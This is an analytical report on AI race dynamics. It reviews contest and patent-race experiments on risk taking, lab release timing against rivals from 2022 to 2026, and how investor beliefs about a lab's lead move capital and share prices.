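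Lifters announced at least 1.8 kg more when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the effect shrank, and after 17th place lifters took no more risk than when they were in the lead. The differences between neighboring places were largest between first and second, and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. The lifters seem to have responded to what they could gain by moving up, not only to how far behind they were. A lab with a realistic chance of taking the lead might likewise take more risks than one far behind.

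Athletes were at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this difference to the pressure of leading.

*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams that started the second stage of a contest from unequal positions. The data did not support the theoretical prediction that trailing teams would gamble because they had little to lose.

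### Leaderboards and patent races

A lab that is behind can also try to catch up by working harder, without cutting precautions. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied how public rankings affect effort in 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. The average prize was about $30,000. Every contest had a live leaderboard, so they modeled the teams' decisions and simulated the same contests without one. They estimated that leaderboards increased the number of entries by 21% on average and improved the best score by 1.7%.

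They also ran a randomized trial with 220 students in 44 small contests, each with a $50 gift card as its prize. Half the contests had a leaderboard. Those without one averaged about 32 fewer entries, a very large difference given the overall average of 24. But the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback, so some of the difference may come from players seeing their own scores rather than their rivals'.

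On Kaggle, stronger and weaker teams responded differently when a new entry clearly beat the previous best score. Teams that finished outside the top ten submitted about 4% fewer entries afterward, while those that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more. This resembles the weightlifting result, in which athletes just behind the leaders responded most. The Kaggle comparison may overstate the difference, though, because submitting more entries after a setback also helps a team finish in the top ten.

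In a patent race, players pay for research in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested a theory that the leader should invest more than the follower and pull further ahead. In the laboratory, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not move towards a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, but this may just reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race went on.

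A newer experiment, Kassab and Xie's (2025) *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer effect of position. Players chose between no effort, low effort and high effort in each round. Tied players worked hardest, then leaders, then followers. In theory, a follower two or more steps behind should give up, while the leader continues at low effort. Tied players should both choose high effort, even though this wastes money, because a player who chose less would let the other win.

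Kassab and Xie assigned the starting positions, so a player who began two steps behind had not fallen behind by being careful, as a lab in the 2026 race might have. A difference in effort at the start is therefore better evidence of how being behind affects players. They also cite an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which stronger competition led tied firms to invest more in research and lagging firms to invest less.

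The patent-race results fit the idea that close races are more intense, but they do not show that close races are less safe, because players could not trade precautions for speed. A follower who gave up spent less on research. If the experiments had included a safety choice, that follower might also have dropped precautions.

### Strategy games about AI

Strategy games come closer to the decisions labs face. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of AI companies and governments and decide how to develop and regulate the technology over several turns. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It concludes that races were destabilizing and that cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe.

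These games include negotiation, secrecy and espionage, which the simpler experiments leave out. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the organizers did not randomly put some players ahead and others behind. Players also know the exercise is about the dangers of AI, which may influence how they play.

### Changing the displayed position

In most of the experiments and contests above, people saw their true position, or something close to it. The 2026 race displayed both players' progress after every round, and weightlifters could read the results on a public board. Beliefs therefore changed along with actual positions, which makes their effects hard to separate, as with real labs. The student contests came closer to separating them because they randomized who saw a leaderboard. They show that information about scores affects effort, but not how people respond when they wrongly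 believe they are behind.

At least one experiment has tested whether people's beliefs about being ahead or behind affect their effort. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) ran a key-pressing contest and, partway through, gave people randomly chosen messages about how they stood against an opponent. Those told they were slightly behind increased their effort the most. Belief alone can therefore make people try harder, at least for a few minutes at a dull task. The contest did not ask participants to make any choices about safety.

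Kaggle's data could provide a similar test on a larger scale. Its live leaderboard scores each entry on one part of the test data, while the prizes depend on another part that stays hidden until the end. The two scores have a correlation of 0.99, but small differences can change the rankings when many teams score close together. The eventual winner was first on the public leaderboard in only 29 of the 57 contests that Lemus and Marshall studied, and in one contest the winner was 54th. A researcher could compare teams with the same hidden score but different public ranks. Each team's first entry would give the cleanest comparison, because teams that submit many entries can tune them to the public data.

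Researchers could adapt the 2026 race to measure how players' beliefs about the gap affect safety. Players would see their own steps but not their rival's moves, since anyone who saw every move could calculate the true gap. The screen would instead show an estimate of the gap with a random error of up to one step in either direction. Players would be told that the estimate could be wrong, so the experiment would involve no deception. They would earn a small bonus for guessing the true gap accurately. Setbacks would have to affect losers as well as winners, so that players who were behind would still have something to lose by taking risks.

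Suppose 65% of players who are actually tied play unsafe when the screen shows them one step behind, compared with 55% when it shows them one step ahead. Their true positions are the same and the error is random, so belief explains the ten-point difference. The players' guesses about their position would indicate how far they trusted the screen. If the two groups' average guesses differed by only one step instead of two, believing oneself a step further behind would raise unsafe play by about ten points. An 80% chance of detecting this ten-point difference between the groups would require about 370 people in each group if each made one decision. That is more than twice as many people in total as Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed.

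## Whether labs time their releases against rivals

Researchers can't randomly assign real labs different estimates of how far ahead or behind they are, but launch dates are public, and reporters have sometimes found out why a lab changed one. A lab worried about a rival can announce a model earlier without changing when people can use it. It can also release the model earlier, which may use up spare time in the schedule or shorten testing. It can also drop planned work, including safety tests, to meet the new date. Of these changes, only dropping safety tests directly reduces safety, and it is also the hardest to see from outside.

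### ChatGPT and the rumor about Claude

At one point in 2022, OpenAI considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. It launched ChatGPT on November 30 instead. Four unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November, and that Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of them remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks."

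The rumor was true, but Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. If Altman expected a launch within weeks, he was wrong, and OpenAI could have kept its March date and still launched in the same month as Anthropic. Reuters' sources described the rumor but not how soon Altman expected Anthropic to launch, so it is unclear how far off he was, if at all.

Accounts from the time make the launch sound less urgent. Altman's original announcement called ChatGPT "an early demo", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in early 2023 that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

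A lab might expect little of a product and still rush to release it, because doing so takes few resources and a rival would otherwise be first. But the people who spoke to Reuters did so more than three years later, knowing what ChatGPT had become, and they may remember the decision as more dramatic than it was. The Atlantic's 2023 report supports their account, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

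The ChatGPT launch probably moved by about three and a half months, which would be the largest shift in any of these cases. However, that figure compares different products, because the March plan was tied to GPT-4 and ChatGPT ran on an older model. There is little evidence about safety work. According to the account in Willison's 2023 post, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. OpenAI evidently did not think the launch needed the whole safety staff, but those who worked on it could still have run every test they had planned.

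### Google's code red and Bard

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better documented. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and, citing an internal memo and a recording, that chief executive Sundar Pichai had redirected teams to respond. Google had less reason to think its technology was behind, because it had demonstrated its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. But ChatGPT changed Google's view of how much people wanted such a product and how soon a rival might use one to threaten its search business.

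On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a light version of LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. At first only selected testers could use Bard. In one of Google's promotional examples, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had done in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. A Google presentation in Paris also disappointed many viewers that day, so the mistake may not account for the whole fall.

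Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, about six weeks after announcing it. The February date therefore affected when people heard about Bard, but Google still had weeks to test it before release. The error was in an advertisement, which anyone at Google could have checked in minutes. Hurrying the announcement cost shareholders money but did not necessarily make the product less safe.

The dates are consistent with Google responding to Microsoft, but they do not show that Google had planned to announce Bard later. It is more plausible that ChatGPT hastened Bard's release, because Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for well over a year and then released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". In the same article, the institute's managing director,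 Sarah Myers West, called the competition a race to the bottom and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

Three years later the positions were reversed, with Altman declaring a code red at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the order to December 1 and reports that Altman told employees to delay plans for advertising in ChatGPT and work on the models instead. The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push* also reports that OpenAI paused projects outside its core business and moved teams.

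The Verge reported on December 5 that OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December but was now aiming for December 9. The report, summarized in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week* (2025), relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The model came out on December 11, at most 20 days earlier than originally planned.

Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters on launch day that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. Her denial does not really contradict the unnamed sources. A company cannot build a model like GPT-5.2 in ten days, so most of the work must have come before the order. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* that the model had a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, well before Gemini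 3 came out. The code red could still have moved the release date or changed the final tuning.

A copy of The Verge's report on techyes adds that OpenAI often changes release dates because of development problems, a shortage of servers or a rival's launch. OpenAI missed even the new target date for this model by two days. A change of a week or two is therefore ordinary at OpenAI, and the claim that Google prompted this one depends on the unnamed sources being right about the reason.

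Some OpenAI employees wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to have more time to develop it, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*. The extra time could have gone to safety work, or to making a better product. Delaying the advertisements reduced OpenAI's revenue, not its safety.

On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared. His remark is unusually useful evidence because it lets us compare a lab's belief with what happened afterwards. By his account, OpenAI overestimated the threat when it moved staff and probably a launch date in response. But Altman had reasons to play down the damage. The code red may also have helped limit it, although ten days is a short time for that.

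### Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra

In the best-documented case from the second half of 2026, sources described a competitive motive for a release before it happened, so they could not have invented the motive afterwards to fit the date. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that OpenAI released the model on September 3 and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Three unnamed people then told Reuters that Anthropic, ahead of its share sale, was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, September 19, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

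Anthropic had some evidence that it was losing ground. In data from Ramp, an expense-management company, Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. But Anthropic's revenue run rate was still far higher, at above $65 billion at the end of July compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

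Some investors told Reuters that they were reconsidering whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier to businesses, while others thought its lead was too large for Astra to threaten soon. A company about to sell shares has to care about the first group even if its own managers agree with the second. The release may therefore have been a response to investors' beliefs about Anthropic's lead, without any change in the company's own beliefs.

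It is less clear what Anthropic changed. Reuters did not name the model or give an earlier planned date, so Opus 5.5 may have come out when Anthropic had intended. It came out nineteen days after Astra, too soon for Anthropic to have started the model in response. Astra could have affected at most the date, the price and how Anthropic presented the model.

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, at launch, the company said Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date and that outside groups had evaluated it. Anthropic also gave the model safeguards that it had previously kept for the more advanced Fable 5.1. These are Anthropic's own claims, and even its most rigorous testing might have lasted longer without Astra, but they are some evidence that the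 company didn't cut testing.

OpenAI released two cheaper versions of Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within hours of Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5. OpenAI could have read in the news three days earlier that Anthropic was considering a launch. But OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, so it had a reason to release them that month regardless of Anthropic's plans.

### Launches on the same day

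A similar pair of launches had attracted more attention on February 5, 2026, when, according to the University of Oxford's Oxford e-Research Centre (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* called the launches "synchronized", which suggests a plan, though launches can coincide without one.

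Suppose that two labs each make 20 notable launches a year, on days chosen at random from 250 working days. Each launch by the first lab has roughly a 20/250 chance of falling on the same day as one by the second. The expected number of same-day pairs is therefore

20 × 20/250 = 1.6 a year.

Also counting launches one working day apart roughly triples the number of chance pairs, to 4.8. This number depends heavily on which launches count as notable, because halving the number of launches at both labs divides it by four.

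| Launches per lab per year | Expected same-day pairs | Expected pairs within one working day | Chance of two or more same-day pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.43 | about 1% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.2 | about 6% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 4.8 | about 48% |

Anthropic and OpenAI launched products on the same day at least twice in 2026, on February 5 and September 22. If every new model, agent and developer tool counts, 20 launches a year is a reasonable guess, and two same-day launches would not be surprising. OpenAI released main models on about nine dates between December 2025 and November 2026, so the middle row is closer if only models count. Its 6% chance is low enough to raise suspicion that the labs timed their releases, but too high to show that they did.

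Labs also do not choose launch days at random. Both of these pairs fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If labs launched only on those days, they would have 150 days to choose from, and with ten launches each the chance of two or more pairs would rise to about 14%. Holidays and industry events narrow the choice further.

The few minutes between the February launches seem harder to dismiss as coincidence. If two labs choose the same day and each launches at a random moment in an eight-hour working day, the chance that they launch within 15 minutes of each other is about 6%. If both prefer the same two hours of the morning, it is about 23%. One lab may also have had its announcement ready and published it as soon as it saw the other's. That would be deliberate timing, but it would have moved the release by only minutes and would not have caused the lab to skip any tests.

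Both companies also had a reason to launch that week that was unrelated to the other's model. They were about to show competing advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football championship, on February 8. A company paying for one of the most expensive advertising slots in the world would naturally want something new to sell when its ad ran. Fortune (2026) described the two releases as part of a rivalry that had spread from model performance to brand and trust.

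People in the industry expect the labs to respond to each other's releases. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told Reuters that after each Anthropic release "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow", and vice versa. But releases would often fall close together by chance. A lab with 20 launches a year has about a one-in-three chance of at least one launch in any given five working days, and for a lab with ten the chance is about 18%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, one week after Anthropic's latest model, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) pointed out, but that timing could easily be chance.

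Larger clusters look more striking than they are, partly because writers choose the period after seeing the launches. The CODEW's *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026) counted releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in early September. If five labs each made 20 launches a year at random, the chance that at least four would launch in a particular three working days is about 1%. But a year contains 248 overlapping periods of that length, so about two and a half of them should contain such a cluster. Only three of the models in monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* (2026) came out in those eight days in April. The fourth, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, had come out more than a week earlier.

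The order of launches would be a better test than how close together they are. Shared events and favorite weekdays push both labs towards the same dates, but they give neither lab a reason to go second. If OpenAI tended to respond to Anthropic, it should be second in most of the close pairs. By chance, it would be second in at least 15 out of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The test would miss a lab that sometimes tries to launch just before its rival and sometimes just after, because the two habits would cancel out.

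### Other reasons for a launch date

Labs sometimes can't choose their release dates. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, but gave it only to about 20 partners at the US government's request, according to claudefa.st's *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. It released the model generally on July 9, after the Commerce Department had cleared it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 at the same time, but OpenAI had been waiting for permission, not responding to Meta. The newsletter writer mtslive noted in *The Frontier Widens* that GPT-5.6 had been ready for some time. Meta could have chosen its date to match OpenAI's, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Anthropic reportedly responded to GPT-5.6 with a promotion for Claude Fable 5, which put pressure on OpenAI without requiring any lab to rush a model.

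Labs set conference dates months ahead, but they can still hold back a release planned for one. Huxiu's *你放假，AI在进化* (2026), a Chinese review of the week's AI news, reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds just before its developer conference on September 29. OpenAI went ahead with an agent called Dots and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

Release dates also depend on when training runs finish, because a lab that has paid for a run wants to start earning from it. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug that model's own training. Altman said this had let the company ship the model much faster. If all labs are speeding up this way, they will launch more often, and more of their launches will coincide. monkfrom.earth explains the April cluster similarly, arguing that labs working with the same ideas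 and hardware will arrive at similar models at about the same time.

Customer demand can also affect when labs release models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, with businesses moving to cheaper models. This could explain why both labs released cheaper models on September 22. But a price war is itself a form of rivalry, which makes it harder to test whether rivalry explains the timing. In a price war, each lab responds to its rival's public prices and doesn't need a belief about whose hidden model is better.

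A lab may also hurry because it really is behind. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, judged in April that OpenAI's coding models had trailed for about six months, until GPT-5.5 brought the company back to the frontier. A lab in that position keeps losing customers, so it has good reason to release a better model as soon as it is ready, whatever it expects its rival to do next. Reuters reported that OpenAI also put more people on Codex after Anthropic's Claude Code improved in late 2025. A year earlier, Amodei had moved Anthropic researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These changes took months to produce a model, so their effect is hard to see in any single launch date.

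The timing of a change can help show whether a lab is responding to a real loss or to a sudden belief that a rival is a threat. A lab that is steadily losing customers should work faster for months, while one reacting to news should change its plans within days, as OpenAI reportedly did in November 2022 and December 2025. Even then, managers may have learned something true from the news. Gemini 3 was a strong model, and if Altman was right, OpenAI only misjudged how much it would hurt the company.

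### What would show intent

A lab can time a release against a rival's only if it knows or guesses when the rival will launch. Leaks often make this possible. On November 5, 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI下一代模型或周五亮相，Astra、Sol等传闻细节仍有限* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed a claim by the technology site The Information that OpenAI might release its next models that Friday. Early users were already posting about GPT-6.2 Astra on X. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the following Monday, at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. Anthropic could therefore have timed its launch against OpenAI's. But it was also about to sell shares during a price war, and either the sale or the price war would have been reason enough to release a cheaper, better model that week.

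A dated internal schedule would be much stronger evidence, particularly with an earlier version showing a different launch date and a message explaining the change. Testimony under oath would also help, and a public statement from someone who made the decision is nearly as good. For example, in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Executives rarely volunteer that they hurried a product, since customers may not like to hear it, so an admission deserves more weight than a denial. Unnamed employees can be right, but they may have lost an argument about the date or know only part of the reason for it.

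Qi argues that the economic model in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* makes testable predictions about clusters of release dates. But releases also cluster when labs finish training runs at about the same time or time them around the same event, so clusters would not show that labs were trying to release before their rivals.

Evidence that a lab timed a release against a rival would not show what the lab gave up to do so. Suppose a lab moves a release from December 20 to December 11. If it had planned to finish its safety tests on December 8 and then spend the time until release adding servers and preparing customers, it loses nine days of preparation but no tests. If the tests were due to end on December 18, it loses up to a week of testing, unless it adds staff and finishes them sooner. An outsider would see the same nine-day change in both cases.

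To tell them apart, a researcher would need the lab's test plan from before the rival's news and a record of the tests the lab ran. Labs list many of their completed tests in system cards, but those lists don't show which tests they canceled. None of the accounts of ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 or Opus 5.5 described here includes such a plan. The best-known allegation that a lab rushed its safety tests to meet a launch date concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024.

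## How investor belief moves money and computing power

A lab can change a launch date in a few days, but it must order data centers for later models years ahead, mostly with other people's money. Investors who think a lab is ahead expect it to earn more, so they pay more for its shares. The lab can then raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. It spends the money on chips and researchers, which may give it the best model even if it did not have the best one when they invested.

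### What a high valuation saves

If a company raises an amount *K* by selling new shares, and is worth *V* after the deal, the new investors own

*K* / *V*

of it. Raising $30 billion therefore costs 3% of a company worth $1 trillion after the deal, and 6% of one worth $500 billion. A founder who owned 10% before would have 9.7% left in the first case and 9.4% in the second. Alternatively, the more valuable company could also sell 6% and raise $60 billion, which would buy twice as much computing power.

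Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, selling about 6.7% of the company if that valuation included the new money. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that demand for the new Anthropic shares was intense, while demand for existing OpenAI shares was said to be weaker. The two labs' best public models were almost level on Epoch AI's index that June, so investors probably did not prefer Anthropic because they believed its models were much better. Fortune pointed to reports that Anthropic's finances were stronger.

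Valuation matters less to a lab with a rich parent company. Axios reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. A company worth $3.5 trillion that raised all of that by selling shares would give up about 2.2% of its ownership, or 2% if its valuation were 10% higher. Google can also pay for chips with profits from its search business, whereas OpenAI depends on investors' continued confidence.

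### When a false lead can become a real one

Suppose investors wrongly believe a lab is one month ahead, and the extra money they provide gives it *g* months of real lead. They then discover the true lead and fund the lab accordingly, which produces a lead of *g*² months, then *g*³, and so on. If *g* is 0.5, the lead shrinks from half a month to a quarter and then an eighth, so the original mistake soon stops mattering. If *g* is 1.2, the lead grows from 1.2 months to 1.44 and then 1.73, so the lab becomes the leader because of the mistake.

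Nobody has measured *g*, and it probably differs between labs. Anthropic's accounts suggest several reasons why it might be low.

Money does not immediately buy computing power. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that cloud providers had at times been unwilling to supply all the capacity the company wanted. Capacity rented at short notice is also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term computing power, which cost much more per unit than its long-term contracts, and $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

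Some of the money investors put into a lab goes to its rivals. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, so investors who back Anthropic because they think it will beat Google are helping to pay for Google's data centers. If investors become more optimistic about AI in general, every lab can buy more chips without any of them necessarily gaining on the others.

Better models may not bring in enough money to keep the loop going either. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would find it much harder to leave its own contracts, which as of November 2 committed it to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Franzen points to one equipment lease that costs about $125.2 billion over five years. That is about $25 billion a year,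 more than a third of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Franzen also notes that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. The loop could then reverse, with doubts about the company making capital expensive just when it needed cash to keep its computing power. A lab that borrowed or signed leases thanks to a false reputation would be especially vulnerable, because it would still owe the money after investors discovered their mistake.

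### Measuring belief in share prices

Economists use event studies to estimate how news changes what investors think a company is worth. A share may rise on the day of a launch simply because the whole market rose. The method therefore calculates an abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return predicted from the market:

*AR* = *R* − (α + β*R*<sub>m</sub>).

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's. Researchers use data from before the event to estimate α, the share's usual daily drift, and β, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.5 should rise by about 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%.

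Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. The table applies the formula to Google's parent, Alphabet, over five trading days, using the S&P 500 index as the market. For simplicity, it assumes that α is 0 and β is 1.

| November 2025 | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.3% | −0.8% | +0.5 |
| 19 | +3.0% | +0.4% | +2.6 |
| 20 | −1.1% | −1.6% | +0.5 |
| 21 | +3.5% | +1.0% | +2.5 |
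| 24 | +6.3% | +1.5% | +4.8 |
| Total | | | +10.9 |

The total abnormal return hardly depends on the choice of β, because the index rose by only about 0.5% over the five days. If Alphabet's abnormal return normally varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, a typical five-day total would be about 3.4 points (1.5 × √5), so 10.9 points is unlikely to be ordinary noise. The abnormal return was worth roughly $370 billion, more than three times what Alphabet lost on the day of Bard's mistake in 2023.

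Almost half of the gain came on the Monday after the release. The model had not changed since Friday, but people had spent the weekend using it and reading about it. On Sunday, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on X that he was switching from ChatGPT to Gemini 3. Part of Monday's rise may therefore have come from a change in the perceived lead, with no change in the actual lead.

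But other news could also explain the rise in Alphabet's shares. Investors had just learned that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had bought a stake in Alphabet. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a large investment in Anthropic on the day Gemini 3 came out, which raised the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. Interest in Google's AI chips was growing too, and a company can sell good chips without having the best model.

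OpenAI had no public shares, so investors who had lost confidence in it could only sell shares in companies connected to it. The Japanese company SoftBank was one of OpenAI's largest backers. Its shares fell about 10% on November 25, Tokyo's first trading day after the weekend. Japan's Nikkei index barely moved that day, so SoftBank's abnormal return was about −10%, whatever its β. News reports blamed the fall on Gemini 3.

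Gemini 3 is unlikely to explain all of SoftBank's fall in value. SoftBank was then worth roughly $150 billion, so it lost about $15 billion. It was due to own about 11% of OpenAI. If the loss came entirely from that stake, investors must have cut their estimate of OpenAI's value by about $136 billion, more than a quarter of the $500 billion valuation at which its employees had sold shares the month before. Investors were also worried about how SoftBank would pay for its commitments to OpenAI, which could have made the fall larger. OpenAI could still raise money, and its valuation had reached $852 billion by the following June.

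An event study of a change at the top of a leaderboard would come closer to measuring belief alone, because the leader can change without a better model. But other news can easily outweigh the effect. On November 21, 2024, Google regained first place in Arena's ranking, but Alphabet's shares fell by almost 5%, shortly after the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

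### What published studies measure

The best-known studies of share prices and AI releases examine which companies AI will help, not which lab is ahead. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated each US company's exposure to generative AI, meaning how many of its work tasks the technology could do or assist with. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more a day than shares in the least exposed.

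That result suggests that a model release can quickly change the value of companies that had no part in making it. But the result would probably have been similar if Google had released ChatGPT, so it can't be used to estimate the value of OpenAI's lead.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US government bond yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they are even less informative about which lab is ahead. The sell-off in American AI shares after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 had more to do with competition, but it mixed doubts about America's lead with doubts about how many chips AI would need.

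To isolate the effect of a perceived lead, a study could compare how the share prices of companies tied to rival labs move on the same day. If Google releases a strong model, a general rise in confidence about AI should raise the share prices of both Google's suppliers and OpenAI's. A belief that Google has overtaken OpenAI should raise the share prices of Google's suppliers relative to those of OpenAI's. However, the two groups overlap because many suppliers serve several labs.

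### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

A mistaken belief about OpenAI's revenue lasted several weeks in 2026. In September, news reports widely put its run rate at $70 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported on October 9 that this figure had come from the company. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, cited a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had now told investors the run rate was almost $50 billion.

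The higher figure made OpenAI appear to be growing far faster than it was. Its run rate had been just over $40 billion at the end of July, so a rise to $70 billion would have meant growth of about 75% in two months. The true rise, to $50 billion, was about 25%. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so an investor could easily have concluded that the new model was taking the market from Anthropic.

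The $70 billion figure may still have been a fair one to compare with Anthropic's. Mills's sources said it had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion in late November, and OpenAI's had hardly changed since September. If both labs count sales through partners in full, Anthropic's lead is about $11 billion. If both count only their own share, which would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10% and put OpenAI's at $50 billion, the lead is $23 billion to $26 billion. Both comparisons are fair, but comparing $81 billion with $50 billion mixes the two methods and gives a lead of $31 billion.

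The investors misjudged both growth and what the number measured. Correcting the mistake took time, and in late November a newsletter scoreboard still listed a projection of about $70 billion, which a reader glancing at the table could have mistaken for current revenue.

Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported on October 8 that shares in AI companies fell on the news. OpenAI's models were no worse that day, so the fall is evidence that beliefs about a lab can move money. But investors may have sold because they worried that OpenAI could not pay for the chips and data centers it had ordered, or that demand for AI was weaker than they had thought, rather than because they thought OpenAI had lost ground to a rival. If they had believed that OpenAI's missing customers were using Anthropic's Claude, they would have had less reason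 to sell shares in the suppliers that serve both labs.

Prediction markets allow a rough event study of a private company. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's expected value in these markets fell by only about 4% after news of its disappointing third-quarter growth. Traders already knew that its models had done poorly against rivals' that summer, so they learned little from the revenue figure. A small market reaction can therefore mean either that investors do not care about a lead or that they already knew about it.

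### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Buyers can sue over false statements and important omissions in a prospectus, so its claims deserve more weight than those in a launch post. The threat of lawsuits also encourages a company to list every risk it can think of, so any single warning is weaker evidence of what its managers fear.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that its AI improves itself. A lab in that position can use computing power without needing customers for it, by doing research and using the results to build a better model, even if the public never sees the model in between. Rijo quotes an addition from November stating that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If that is right,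 labs could soon turn money into a lead faster than in the past, which would raise *g*.

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of these concerns come from inside the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The prospectus also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI accident. It describes the company's safeguards as "incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

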